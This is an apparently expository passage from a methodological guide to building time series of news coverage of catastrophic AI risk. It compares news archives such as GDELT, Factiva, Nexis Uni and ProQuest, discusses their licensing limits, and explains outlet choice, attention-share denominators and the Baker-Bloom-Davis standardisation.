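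GDELT Cloud's figures cannot extend a series from DOC 2.0. Its continuous coverage starts on 1 March 2026 for events and 8 March for stories. A story here is a cluster of articles, whereas Media Cloud uses the word for a single article. GDELT Cloud also selects its stories, favouring concrete incidents and important company news, so an essay on the end of humanity might never enter the data. According to GDELT Cloud's *Methodology* (2026), the service adds some Arabic and Chinese sources of its own, and a count of stories for several days is not the sum of the daily counts.

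According to the same page, when GDELT Cloud replaced the model that codes events, the old and new versions differed by more than 25% on about two thirds of its country series. GDELT Cloud labels the break and does not join the old and new series. Anyone who starts an AI-risk series with GDELT Cloud should treat it as a new series from March 2026 and expect further breaks.

### Whose news GDELT holds

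*Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) compares GDELT with CC-News, a news archive of similar size, for January to June 2023. CC-News is published by Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that copies large parts of the web and has released this separate news collection since 2016.

| | GDELT | CC-News |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 96,411,230 | 103,932,961 |
| Web domains | 63,325 | 27,032 |
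| Domains also in the other archive | 7.3% | 17.1% |
| Articles in English | 36% | 44% |
| Share from the ten largest domains | 5.9% | 7.7% |

The two archives had only 4,626 domains in common, less than a fifth of the smaller list, so they don't both hold most of the world's news. The difference extends beyond obscure sites, since only six domains appear in the top hundred of both.

The true overlap is probably somewhat larger than 4,626. In El Ouadi and Beskow's list of top domains, several CC-News addresses begin with "www." and none of the GDELT addresses do. If they compared the addresses in that form, they could have counted the same newspaper as two different domains. Correcting this might raise the overlap considerably, but it would not explain why the largest sites differ so much.

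GDELT's count of 63,325 domains also overstates its breadth. El Ouadi and Beskow report that 46% of the dataset comes from domains with ten articles or fewer. This must mean 46% of the domains, because ten articles from every domain would make up less than 1% of the total. About 29,000 domains therefore supplied at most ten articles each in half a year.

The top of the list has a different problem, because it includes data pages and aggregators. GDELT's largest source was shuju.aweb.com.cn, with nearly a million pages in six months, or about 5,500 a day. "Shuju" is Chinese for "data", and no newsroom writes at that rate. The Italian aggregator zazoom.it came second, and msn.com and Yahoo News, which largely republish other outlets' work, together contributed more than a million articles. When aggregators repeat an article about extinction, they inflate the number of hits. Data pages never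 mention extinction, so they inflate only the denominator. CC-News is no cleaner, with over 92,000 pages from Nike.

A rise in AI-risk coverage in GDELT is therefore a rise among the sites that GDELT happened to monitor. El Ouadi and Beskow did not compare subjects, so their study cannot show whether AI coverage would follow a different course in CC-News, but its results are reason enough not to assume that the course would be the same. The practical solution is to name the outlets, which DOC 2.0 allows with `domainis:`, an operator that requires an exact match. The similar `domain:` also matches endings, so in the manual's example, a search for un.org also returns catholicsun.org.

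### What critics say about the coding

Hoffmann and colleagues also object that it is unclear how GDELT adds and drops sources over time, which affects every part of the project. A longer list of sources produces more articles and more events, whatever happens in the world. Hoffmann and colleagues mention a headline in The Economist, "Political protests have become more widespread and more frequent", which rested on an analysis of GDELT data. The claim may well be true, but a growing archive full of false positives could produce the same upward trend. They found that researchers often use the data unfiltered even when they acknowledge the problem.

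Duplication makes this worse, because several outlets report the same event, the software codes it slightly differently each time, and later articles that look back on it can enter the data as new events. GDELT consistently recorded more protests than ICEWS, a comparable database funded by the American military. In a count of articles, the equivalent problem is repeated copies of the same text.

The evidence on GDELT's accuracy is mixed. Hoffmann and colleagues cite one study that found a rank correlation of 0.80 between GDELT's protest data and a hand-coded American dataset. Another study they cite found correlations below 0.3 with three other automated datasets in Latin America. The data may therefore be good enough for some countries and close to useless for others. Some of the difference may come from press freedom, and some from software that works less well for places and languages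 that appear less often in its training material.

Fixed dictionaries and trained coding models also become outdated. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a program trained on the mass demonstrations of the 1960s and 70s may not recognise newer forms of protest. The vocabulary of AI risk changes faster than forms of protest do. A dictionary from 2022 would contain "superintelligence" but probably not "rogue agents".

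Broad labels cause a separate error. Researchers who sort GDELT's AI articles by frame (the angle from which an article presents its subject) often want a frame called something like "risk and safety". Such a frame can include fraud, faulty products and unsafe chatbots as well as existential concerns, so its monthly totals, like those of any broad series, don't show how much coverage is about catastrophic risk. Article selection can also distort the frames. If the dataset includes only articles containing words such as "regulation" or "policy", a frame defined by those words will look common even if it is rare in AI coverage as a whole.

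Such a dataset is still useful if it includes the articles' URLs. The analyst can treat the articles in the risk frame as candidates, fetch the pages and apply the three-part rule. The analyst also needs a sample from outside the frame, because a dictionary that wrongly includes articles about faulty products can also miss articles that plainly describe machines killing everyone.

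## Building a series with Factiva, LexisNexis and other licensed archives

Researchers have to open web pages to check hits in Media Cloud or GDELT, and several of the newspapers that cover AI most closely keep theirs behind paywalls. Licensed archives avoid this problem because publishers supply the text under contract. A Factiva user can read a Wall Street Journal article in full and search all of its text, including a remark about extinction near the end. The archives also go back much further. Factiva has the full text of the New York Times from June 1980, while Media Cloud began in 2007 and GDELT's article timelines start in 2017.

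Besides costing money, licensed archives give users less control over the data. Many library subscriptions restrict bulk downloading and forbid users to analyse the text with software. The search pages show how many articles match a query, but not what share of all articles they make up. Vendors also add and drop newspapers, often without notice, so users may not know which newspapers the archive included when they searched it.

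### Which newspapers each archive holds

*Evaluation of six news aggregator databases*, by Gilbert, Kim and colleagues, compares six databases that American university libraries buy. The comparison, last updated in 2023, checks each database for the ten American newspapers with the largest circulation and for 25 regional ones. The table shows the results for the three best-known databases. Factiva belongs to Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal. Nexis Uni is the LexisNexis product for universities, and U.S. Newsstream is ProQuest's collection of American news.

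| | Factiva | Nexis Uni | U.S. Newsstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of all kinds | 30,000 | 17,000 | 1,272 |
| Ten largest newspapers, current full text | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 25 regional newspapers, current full text | 24 | 7 | 10 |
| New York Times | From 1980 | From 1980 | From 1980 |
| Wall Street Journal | From 1979 | Abstracts only | From 1984 |
| Washington Post | From 1977 | None since October 2020 | From 1987 |
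| Los Angeles Times | From 1985 | Last six months | From 1985 |

The number of sources in a database is a poor guide to its quality. Nexis Uni has 13 times as many sources as U.S. Newsstream, but it has only three of the largest newspapers, compared with U.S. Newsstream's nine, and it keeps one of those three, the Los Angeles Times, for only six months. The totals are also uncertain. The INSEAD business school's library page *Factiva* gives a total of 14,000 news sources in 22 languages for that database, while Gilbert and colleagues give 30,000 sources in 32 languages. Some of the difference may be company reports and other material that isn't news. Gilbert and colleagues also give two different figures for U.S. Newsstream's regional papers, 10 and 20, but their list of titles supports the lower one.

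Researchers don't seem to choose on these grounds. Buntain, Liebler and Webster (2023), whose abstract appears in Syracuse University's *Liebler co-authors paper on news content analysis*, reviewed news studies from 2015 to 2020. They found that Nexis Uni was the most common database and that researchers rarely justified the choice. Readers of an AI series based on "major newspapers in Nexis" should ask which ones. A series without the Washington Post and with only abstracts of the Wall Street Journal will miss much of the best-resourced American reporting on AI companies.

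All of these archives have poor coverage of outlets that never had a print edition. Gilbert and Watkins, in a 2020 study cited by Gilbert and colleagues, searched four large databases for 47 such outlets and found only 14 in any of them. This gap matters more for AI than for most subjects because so much AI reporting appears on technology sites and in newsletters.

### Downloads, text mining and language models

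| Service | Text supplied | Download limit | Analysis by program | Total for a denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factiva | Full articles | 100 at a time | Forbidden under typical library licences; paid interface | A second search |
| Nexis Uni | Full articles, some abstracts | 250 at a time, 1,000 in all | Depends on the licence; paid interface | A second search |
| U.S. Newsstream | Full articles | 100 at a time, 20,000 in all if the library allows it | Through TDM Studio, a separate subscription | A second search |
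| Guardian Open Platform | Full Guardian articles | A program can page through results | Subject to its terms | Supplied with each request |
| New York Times Archive API | Metadata only | One month per request | Metadata only | Count the month's records |

The limits for the first three services come from the detailed listing by Gilbert and colleagues. Their main text gives different limits, 100 articles for Nexis Uni and 180,000 words for U.S. Newsstream. Libraries can also negotiate their own terms, so the limits at a particular library may differ.

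Factiva's terms are the strictest. BYU Library's *Database License Terms* rules out systematic downloading, data mining, text mining and "trend analysis functions". On a strict reading, the last item would forbid any news-volume series, even one built from counts copied by hand. Researchers have published counts from Factiva, so some libraries must read the clause less strictly, but it is worth asking a librarian before starting. The University of Zurich warns that database providers suspend access, and advises users to download only as many articles as they can reasonably read. NTU Library in Singapore tells users that the subscription is for reading and excludes large-scale analysis.

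Licences can also restrict the use of language models. ACA Library, an academic library, reported in March 2026 that the AI clauses it had seen usually forbade uploading licensed text to train a model. Such a clause might permit labelling articles with a prompt, since that doesn't train the model. But Paterson's *Text or data mining and use of AI* told users of the City St George's library in London in July 2026 that most of its suppliers don't allow their content to be used as input to generative AI at all. That would rule out pasting even a single article into a chatbot to ask whether it mentions extinction.

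Vendors do sell the missing rights. Dow Jones (2026) announced in January that more than 8,000 Factiva sources were licensed for use with generative AI, through paid interfaces aimed at companies. That is about a quarter of the 30,000 sources that Gilbert and colleagues counted, so an analyst who pays for access should check which newspapers it includes. Factiva's new search page also uses Google's Gemini models to summarise search results, but these summaries can't replace a classifier because they don't label each article.

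LexisNexis sells programmatic access separately from Nexis Uni. The Mass Mobilization in Autocracies Database, a record of protests, drew its articles from such an interface through a deliberately broad query, and software then narrowed down the results. The same method would suit AI risk, because a narrow query misses articles with unusual wording, but many researchers cannot afford the access.

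ProQuest's TDM Studio, a workspace for analysing text from ProQuest's databases, is the most practical option for those whose library pays for it. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, used it to collect 14,752 full-text articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" from 14 American outlets, and measured their tone with a word-counting program. This isn't possible at every university. Georgetown University Library lists ProQuest, Factiva, EBSCO and LexisNexis among the providers that either forbid text mining or offer no way to do it there.

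### Counting without downloading

A basic series requires only two numbers per week, and both appear on the search page. *On the Replicability of Data Collection Using Online News Databases* (Karstens, Soules and Dietrich, 2023) reports counts of up to 4.1 million articles from Nexis Uni, far more than anyone could download from it.

For each week, the analyst searches a fixed list of newspapers for the topic words and records the number of hits. A second search of the same newspapers and dates, without the topic words, gives the total number of articles. A year takes 104 searches, which is tedious but possible in a day or two. To measure precision, the analyst sorts the hits by date, draws random numbers, opens the articles at those positions and applies the coding rule. A few hundred articles are enough for a first estimate, and a person can read that many without breaking the archive's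 terms of use.

The totals are approximate because what counts as one article varies in these archives. Snider and Janda (1998), in *Newspapers in Bytes and Bits*, report as many as five identical articles from one publication, and long articles that the database had split, along with their boxes, into three or four pieces. Factiva and U.S. Newsstream have a setting that hides duplicates, and counts made with it on aren't comparable with counts made with it off.

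Dates can also be wrong. When Karstens and colleagues searched Factiva for January, the results sometimes included articles labelled 31 December. Searching for 1 January alone could return a different number of articles than searching for the whole month and then narrowing the results to that day. They suspected that Factiva uses one date for searching and another for sorting. These errors affect a daily series most. Researchers can check whether they matter for a weekly series by comparing the sum of several weekly searches with one search over the same period.

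### Services from a single newspaper

Two newspapers let programs query their own archives directly. The Guardian's service is the more useful for AI risk because, as *ReGKG-2025* notes, it provides the text of articles. A request for one week could contain these parameters:

```
q           = "artificial intelligence" AND "human extinction"
from-date   = 2026-01-05
to-date     = 2026-01-11
show-fields = bodyText
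```

The response includes the number of matching items and the text of those on the first page of results. Leaving out `q` gives a count of everything the Guardian published that week, including crosswords and picture galleries, which the analyst can exclude by content type. The current terms of use are worth reading before the analyst passes the text to a language model.

The New York Times Archive API returns a record for every article in a given month, with its headline, a summary and usually its opening lines. A program can use these records to find articles mainly about catastrophic AI risk, since the coding rule for that level depends on the headline and the first 100 words. Most passing mentions won't appear in the records, so the analyst can search for them in Factiva or ProQuest's copy of the newspaper and check the total against the Times's own records.

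A series from one newspaper mostly reflects that newspaper's editors and reporters. If the Guardian hires two people to cover AI safety, its count will rise even if no other outlet changes anything. But errors in a single-newspaper series are much easier to trace, so it makes a good check on a larger series.

### Missing agency reports

Vendors call a newspaper "full text" when they hold complete articles from it, even if they don't hold every article. Snider and Janda explain that newspapers often buy the right to print agency reports and syndicated columns but not to pass them on to a database. EBSCO, another vendor, is unusually open about these gaps. Its title list for the Newspaper Source Plus database marks some sources "Cover-to-Cover" and others "All Staff Articles" (EBSCO, 2026). The Abilene Reflector Chronicle, a Kansas newspaper, is in the second group, so an Associated Press report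 on AI extinction that it printed would not appear under its name.

Weaver and Bimber (2008) tried to measure how much coverage LexisNexis misses. According to Pacific Standard's *The Blind Spot of Search Engines*, they searched LexisNexis and Google News for articles on nanotechnology published between January 2006 and August 2007, and found that LexisNexis had missed more than half of the stories in major papers. The figure may overstate what was missing from print, because Google News searched newspapers' websites, where the Associated Press allowed newspapers to post reports they had never printed.

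The databases did better in Snider and Janda's earlier test, which searched 52 of the largest American newspapers for Associated Press reports on an April 1997 decision about digital television. A clipping service, whose staff read the printed papers, found 21 articles. NEXIS, as LexisNexis's news database was then known, returned 30, and a Dow Jones service that preceded Factiva returned 36. The clipping service found five articles that neither database held, so there were at least 41 in all, of which NEXIS missed at least 27% and Dow Jones at least 12%. Many newspapers were evidently uploading agency reports whether or not they had the right to.

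NEXIS automatically dropped Associated Press copies from any search of a whole group of newspapers, so Snider and Janda searched each newspaper separately. The obvious method, searching the group, would have found far fewer of these copies.

These tests are old, and contracts have changed since. The problem they describe is most serious for regional newspapers, which rely on agencies for national news, and less so for the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal, which write most of their own. Some syndicated columns are probably missing too, since many columnists keep the electronic rights to their work. A series could therefore lose some opinion pieces about AI doom but keep the news reports.

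### Editions, websites and subscriptions

Apart from news agency copy, databases can come close to matching the printed paper. *Hard or Soft Searching?* (Roy, Faulkner and Finlay, 2007) compared one month of articles on physical activity and health in the print editions of two Toronto newspapers with those found in Factiva and another database.

| | Found by hand | Found in databases | Missed by databases |
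|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Star | 21 | 27 | 1 |
| Globe and Mail | 28 | 43 | 1 |

The databases missed one article of 28 in the Star and one of 44 in the Globe and Mail, or about 3% overall. The human reader missed 16 in the Globe and Mail alone, half of which contained only a line or a very brief mention of the subject. For AI risk, a person leafing through newspapers would find most of the articles that are mainly about extinction but overlook many that mention it in passing, so a manual search of print is not a perfect standard either.

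The databases missed the two articles for different reasons. The Star had reprinted one from a foreign newspaper that hadn't granted the databases the rights. The other, about a New Year's run in Toronto, may have appeared only in a local edition of the Globe and Mail. Large newspapers print several editions a day, and an archive may store just one. In Snider and Janda's test, the Chicago Tribune ran its own correspondent's article in one edition and an agency report in another. NEXIS held the first edition and Dow Jones the second, so each lacked the other's article. Gale's historical archive of the Daily Mail also leaves out the Scottish and Irish editions, and Gale could not assemble a complete run of the Saturday magazine.

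The University of Vermont tells library users that an article may have different titles in print and online, or may appear in only one of the two. Some databases file the versions as separate sources. Selecting both will count many articles twice, while selecting only print will miss articles that ran only on the website. For recent years, the web version is usually the best choice if the archive has it, because most AI coverage now appears online first. For a series that starts in the 1990s, print is the only consistent option.

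In *Database Search Results Can Differ from Newspaper Microfilm*, Youngblood, Bishop and Worthington (2013) found enough discrepancies for the New York Times to warn against assuming that a database always matches the printed paper. In *Yesterday’s papers and today’s technology*, Deacon (2007) accepts digital archives as a substitute for newspapers but urges caution with those that hold only text. A text-only record doesn't show whether a warning about AI ran with a photograph and a banner headline or at the foot of a page.

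Two people who run the same search in the same database may get different results. In *Factiva and Canadian Newsstand Major Dailies*, Driedger and Weimer (2015) searched for coverage of a disputed multiple sclerosis treatment at three Canadian universities. Factiva's results differed considerably from one university to another. Any user could change settings that then applied to everyone at the university, so one person's filter could reduce the next person's count. ProQuest's Canadian database kept each user's settings separate. Factiva may have changed this since, but checking every setting before each search takes only a minute.

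Repeating a search in one place can also produce a different count. From February to October 2019, Karstens and colleagues ran the same searches roughly once a week for articles published between 2011 and 2018. In Nexis Uni, the lowest count was about 0.1% below the highest for one query and 8% below it for another. Factiva was steadier on most queries, but its count of Associated Press articles rose by nearly half when it began to include the agency's photo service. An analyst should therefore treat a change of a few percent between two searches of a licensed archive as noise.

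### Choosing an archive

| Research aim | First choice | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | Factiva | ProQuest, if Factiva is unavailable |
| Daily monitoring | Media Cloud | Factiva, for paywalled newspapers |
| Many countries | Media Cloud's national collections | GDELT, for Chinese and Japanese |
| Full-text classification | ProQuest TDM Studio | Guardian Open Platform |

For a long history, a few newspapers with unbroken runs are better than many with gaps. Factiva has the New York Times, Wall Street Journal, Washington Post and Los Angeles Times in full text from January 1985, and ProQuest has all four from 1987. These newspapers write most of their own national news, so missing agency reports will have little effect on the counts. The analyst should still check the yearly totals, because a listed start date doesn't rule out gaps. U.S. Newsstream's run of the St. Louis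 Post-Dispatch, for instance, begins in 1988 but has nothing for 1991.

Media Cloud suits daily monitoring because a program can run the same query every morning and get the total number of stories along with the number that match. Its main weakness is paywalled text. INSEAD notes that Factiva provides the full text of the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal on the day of publication, so an analyst can check those two papers by hand when the daily figure changes sharply.

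Factiva has broad coverage for comparing countries, but it was built mainly for business users and needs a separate query for each language. It is most useful for adding a country's leading newspaper when a paywall blocks Media Cloud. ProQuest's news collections can be thin outside the United States. Paluch's wider search found 799 British articles and 1,068 Canadian ones, too few for the comparison he wanted to make, though he had kept only outlets that an American service rates for political leaning.

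Whether an analyst can classify full text depends mostly on what their library has bought. With TDM Studio, they also need to know whether the licence allows a language model to read the articles, or only a program that runs inside the workspace. People without access to a university library can start with the Guardian or pay for a commercial news service. According to *ReGKG-2025*, NewsData.io charged $349.99 a month in October 2026 for a plan with two years of past news and $1,299.99 for one with ten, with discounts of up to 90% for academics. Both plans limit the number of requests, so it makes sense to settle the query on a free archive before paying.

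## Choosing outlets and a denominator

After choosing an archive, the analyst must decide which of its outlets to count. The resulting counts describe only those outlets, and a different list can give a different trend for the same months. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles about AI from 18 news sites for the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The increase varied widely by outlet. BuzzFeed published about three times as many articles after the launch as before, and Forbes more than six times as many. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles dated from before the launch, which implies a rise of roughly a hundredfold.

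### Four ways to choose outlets

Economists who measure uncertainty from news text mostly use a few leading newspapers. They follow the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, which counts articles that mention the economy, uncertainty and government policy together. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built the main American version from ten newspapers. Iacoviello and Tong (2026), in *The AI-GPR Index*, used only three for a daily index of geopolitical risk from 1960 to 2025, which still gave them about 5 million articles to score. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses only the Wall Street Journal. It draws on 7,787 articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025, or about 65 a month, and defines AI risk broadly enough to include regulation.

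The closest precedent for an AI-risk series is an index of uncertainty about AI's economic effects. Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, used articles from 20 well-known outlets in Factiva because they form a stable and comparable set. Two of Reyes's choices would cause problems in a count of catastrophic-risk coverage. The 20 outlets include the news agencies Reuters and Agence France-Presse, whose reports the newspapers on the list can reprint, so the same report could be counted more than once. Reyes also excluded editorials, columns and interviews, which contain much of the argument about extinction.

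A short list of elite newspapers over-represents national politics, big business and the interests of a few reporters, and it leaves out local newspapers. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study of four outlets in which one journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of 3,098 AI articles over 11 years. If he had moved to another subject, the count could have dropped even if editors were still as interested in AI. In *Reporting on climate change*, Bohr (2020) similarly criticised research on climate news for usually relying on a handful of prestigious papers, and found that the content of American coverage varied with a newspaper's circulation and political leaning.

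Choosing the most visited open sites brings the sample closer to what most people can read. Ryazanov and colleagues started from a ranking of 25 news sites by traffic and dropped those that require a subscription, including the New York Times and the Washington Post. They searched Google for three keywords on each remaining site, 54 searches in all, and retrieved 15,539 articles. After they removed duplicates, articles in other languages and pages that didn't mention AI in the text, 5,846 articles about AI remained.

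This design over-represents free, high-traffic publishers. The 18 sites include People magazine, five Indian publishers and the aggregator MSN, but no specialist technology magazine. Ryazanov and colleagues concede that paywalled and specialist outlets may shape expert debate at least as much as these sites.

Their abstract describes a tenfold rise in attention, but their monthly averages, 132 articles before the launch and 842 after, give a rise of a little over sixfold. Even that may be too high, because they searched after the period had ended and mention signs that Google favours recent pages. The very small number of early articles from Fox News and MSN could partly reflect what Google still returned by the time they searched.

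A third design sets a quota, a fixed number of outlets for each country or political camp. This deliberately gives small countries and camps more weight than their output would. Media Cloud has collections by country and by partisanship, but Bermejo and colleagues report that half of all its collections contain six outlets or fewer, so the analyst should check the list first. A quota of outlets also doesn't balance the number of articles. In a six-country sample used by Allaham and colleagues, American outlets supplied 64.5% of the articles. The analyst should therefore calculate a figure for each group separately and combine the figures afterwards, if at all.

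Baker and colleagues separated newspapers by political leaning and found that right-leaning and left-leaning papers showed very similar movements in policy uncertainty. The same may not hold for AI risk, since left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets seem to write about different kinds of AI failure. Plotting a separate line for each group would show any difference in their coverage.

The last option is to count everything in the archive. Ten newspapers publish too few relevant articles for a daily index, so Baker and colleagues built one from Newsbank, an archive of about 1,500 American newspapers. The daily index's monthly averages correlate at 0.85 with the ten-newspaper index. They still treat the ten-newspaper version as the main one because newspapers enter and leave Newsbank, which could distort the long-term trend. Counting everything also gives the most weight to the sources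 that publish the most. In an American newspaper archive, these can be local papers carrying the same agency reports, and in GDELT they can be aggregators and data pages.

For catastrophic AI risk, a fixed list of leading newspapers is the best basis for the main line on the chart, because these papers have long archives and write most of their own AI coverage. Free news sites, technology publications and regional newspapers can each have a separate line. If all the lines rise together, the analyst has some reason to generalize about the press as a whole.

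### Attention share

Attention share is the number of relevant articles divided by the number of all articles from the same outlets in the same period. For one outlet *i* in month *t*:

```
X(i,t) = relevant articles(i,t) / all articles(i,t)
```

Suppose a newspaper publishes 4,000 articles in a month, 20 of them about AI risk, and a year later publishes 6,000 in a month, 30 of them about AI risk. The raw count has risen by half, but the attention share is 0.5% both times because the newspaper's total output also rose by half. When a newsroom shrinks and publishes less, the raw count can fall even if the attention share stays the same.

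A share has the weakness of depending on what else the outlet publishes. An election, a war or a new section of shopping advice can lower it while the number of AI-risk articles stays the same. Election and war coverage competes with AI risk for attention, but shopping advice mostly doesn't. Plotting the raw count of AI-risk articles under the share makes it easy to see whether the count changed or only the share did.

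### When the mix of outlets changes

Dividing by the total number of articles does not prevent a misleading trend if the analyst first adds all the outlets together. For example, an archive might contain national papers that give AI risk 1.0% of their articles and local papers that give it 0.2%. If national papers grow from half of the archive's articles to four fifths, the combined share rises from 0.6% to 0.84%, even though the share within each group stays the same.

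| | National papers | Local papers | Pooled total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month: all articles | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| First month: AI-risk articles | 50 | 10 | 60 (0.60%) |
| Later month: all articles | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Later month: AI-risk articles | 80 | 4 | 84 (0.84%) |

The pooled share has risen by 40% although no outlet gives the subject any more of its space. This happens because a pooled share is an average of the outlets' shares, weighted by how much each one publishes:

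```
first month:  0.5 × 1.0% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 0.60%
later month:  0.8 × 1.0% + 0.2 × 0.2% = 0.84%
```

The mix can shift because local newspapers close, national ones publish more online, or the archive adds or loses outlets. Readers can usually find a plausible explanation for the false rise. If the later month followed a well-publicised warning from an AI company, few readers of the chart would think to check whether the mix had changed.

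Fixing the weights solves the problem. If each group has a weight of one half in both months, the result is 0.60% in both. The analyst can do the same with individual outlets by calculating each one's share and taking the plain average, so that a newspaper counts equally whether it publishes 1,000 articles a month or 10,000.

Weighting outlets equally makes the average sensitive to noise from small outlets. At a local paper with 200 articles a month, one extra article on catastrophic AI risk raises the paper's share by half a percentage point. In a panel of 20 outlets, that adds 0.025 points to the average, a quarter of its value if the average is 0.1%. Pooling the small newspapers, calculating their combined share and giving the group a fixed weight removes much of this noise while still largely preventing large outlets from dominating the average.

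### The Baker–Bloom–Davis standardisation

The Economic Policy Uncertainty index goes one step further than a plain average. Baker and colleagues first divide each newspaper's matching articles by its total for the month, giving X(i,t) as above. The remaining steps are:

```
Y(i,t)   = X(i,t) / σ(i)
Z(t)     = [Y(1,t) + Y(2,t) + ... + Y(n,t)] / n
Index(t) = Z(t) × 100 / M
```

Here σ(i) is the standard deviation of newspaper *i*'s monthly share over a baseline period. Dividing by it puts every newspaper's month-to-month variation on the same scale. The number of newspapers is *n*, and M is the mean of Z over the baseline. The index therefore averages 100 in that period, and a value of 150 is 50% above the baseline average. Baker and colleagues used 1985 to 2009 as the baseline for both σ and M.

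Suppose a national paper's share averages 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and a local paper's averages 0.2% with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have an average Y of 2, so M is also 2. If the national paper's share rises to 1.5% for a month and the local paper's doesn't change, Z is (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 and the index is 125. If instead only the local paper's share rises, to 0.3%, the index is also 125, so a rise of 0.1 points at the local paper counts as much as a rise of 0.5 points at the national one.

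The scaling therefore removes the level of coverage. The finished index doesn't show whether AI risk took up 1% of the news or 0.01%, or which newspaper covered it most. Two countries with an index of 150 may differ a hundredfold in how much their newspapers publish on the subject.

The method also gives more weight to newspapers whose coverage is steadier. If the local paper in the example had a standard deviation of 0.2 points instead of 0.1, a 50% rise in its coverage would lift the index to only 117, while the same rise at the national paper would lift it to 133. This weighting makes sense when the swings in coverage are due to chance, but less sense when a newspaper covers AI risk in bursts because it runs occasional investigations.

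Many newspapers published almost nothing on catastrophic AI risk for years. A newspaper with no relevant articles in the baseline period has a standard deviation of zero, so the calculation fails. A newspaper with one or two articles has a standard deviation so small that ordinary coverage later produces a very large Y, which can dominate the average. The baseline should therefore include several years in which every outlet on the list covered the subject, even if that means starting it in 2023.

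Changing the list of newspapers can still distort a standardised series. Landowska, Kłopotek and Zhang (2026), in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland*, applied the method to six newspapers and left out another, Gazeta Podatkowa, because including it caused a break in the series unrelated to policy.

For AI risk, the plain average of attention shares is the better main series, because readers can understand "0.3% of articles" without knowing the baseline. The standardised index is a useful second series because, if the two diverge, one or two newspapers with high or volatile coverage are probably having a large effect on the plain average.

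### Which articles to divide by

Attention share is the fraction of all articles that cover catastrophic AI risk. Some studies instead divide by AI articles or by technology articles, which measures the topic's share of AI or technology coverage.

| Denominator | Question it answers | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | How much of the outlet's output goes to AI risk? | Sport, recipes and live blogs change the total |
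| All AI articles | How much of AI coverage raises the risk? | Depends on a second query, for AI itself |
| Technology articles | How prominent is AI risk in technology reporting? | Outlets define the section differently and move stories between sections |

The numerator has to come from the same set as the denominator. An analyst who divides by articles in the technology section should count only the AI-risk articles in that section. That count will miss stories that moved to the politics or business pages as AI became more important, so the share could fall even as the subject reached the front page.

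Using AI articles as the denominator can hide a large increase in coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues counted articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of human tasks as well as people can). They found 15 in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and 100 in the six months after, but the share of AI articles was about 1.9% in both periods. People who read the news in general became much more likely to come across the idea, even though it was no more common within AI news. Both the count and the share are needed to describe what happened.

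The two denominators fit together in a simple identity:

```
AI-risk articles     AI articles      AI-risk articles
----------------  =  ------------  ×  ----------------
  all articles       all articles       AI articles
```

If AI goes from 2% to 6% of an outlet's articles while the proportion of AI articles that raise catastrophic risk falls from 5% to 4%, the attention share still rises from 0.10% to 0.24%. A larger share of the outlet's articles raise catastrophic risk only because more of them are about AI.

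Ryazanov and colleagues' figures on danger can be broken down in much the same way. They used software to label the situations that sentences describe, such as a warning or a threat. The proportion of AI articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, or by a factor of 1.19, while the monthly number of AI articles rose by a factor of 6.4. Multiplying the two gives about 7.6 times as many articles with a danger label, mostly because of the growth in AI news. (The labels cover fraud and weapons as well as catastrophe, and the calculation uses raw counts because the study has no total for each site.)

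The number of AI articles is also becoming a less stable denominator. As more stories about banks, schools and electricity prices mention AI in passing, a search for "AI" returns far more articles that nobody would expect to discuss extinction. This lowers the share of AI articles that discuss catastrophic risk, even if the number of those articles stays the same. Counting only articles that mention AI in the headline or opening makes the denominator steadier, provided the same rule applies to the AI-risk articles.

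### Weighting by audience

Equal weights treat a newspaper with a small readership like one with a hundred times as many readers. An analyst who wants to estimate what the public could have come across can weight each outlet's attention share by its audience instead:

```
W(t) = w(1) × X(1,t) + w(2) × X(2,t) + ... + w(n) × X(n,t)
```

Each outlet's weight is its share of total visits, so the weights add up to 1. Suppose a free site gets 90 million visits a month and 0.1% of its articles are about AI risk, while a subscription newspaper gets 10 million visits and 1.0% of its articles are about AI risk. The plain average is 0.55%, but the audience-weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1.0% = 0.19%.

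The formula is easy, but good weights are hard to find. Landowska and colleagues mention that the global version of the Economic Policy Uncertainty index weights countries by GDP, which is available on a common basis, but news outlets have no comparable statistic. Web traffic leaves out print readers and may leave out people who use an app or read an email newsletter, while print circulation leaves out people who read online. Traffic to a site also doesn't show which articles visitors opened, and most people who go to a tabloid's site for football results never see its AI coverage. Aggregators distort traffic figures too, since a visit to MSN counts towards MSN's audience even if the visitor reads another outlet's article there.

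Historical audience figures are even harder to find. Ryazanov and colleagues chose their sites from a ranking for June 2023, just after their study period ended. That was reasonable for a study of one year but would be doubtful for one of ten. Even with monthly figures, updating the weights each month brings back the problem of the changing mix. A free site that doubles its audience will pull the average towards its own level of coverage, even if no outlet changes what it publishes. It is better to hold the weights constant for the whole series, then repeat the calculation with weights from another year to see how much the results depend on them. Given these problems, audience weighting works best as a check on the equal-weight series.

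### A model from climate coverage

Researchers have counted climate articles for much longer than AI-risk articles. The best-known project is the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder, which counts articles containing "climate change" or "global warming", or the equivalents in 13 other languages, and publishes new figures every month. *Updated Figures* (2014), from CIRES, the research institute that hosts the project, lists three criteria for choosing outlets: geographical range, circulation and reliable access to archives over time. The third matters because an outlet is of little use in a long series if the team can't search it next year.

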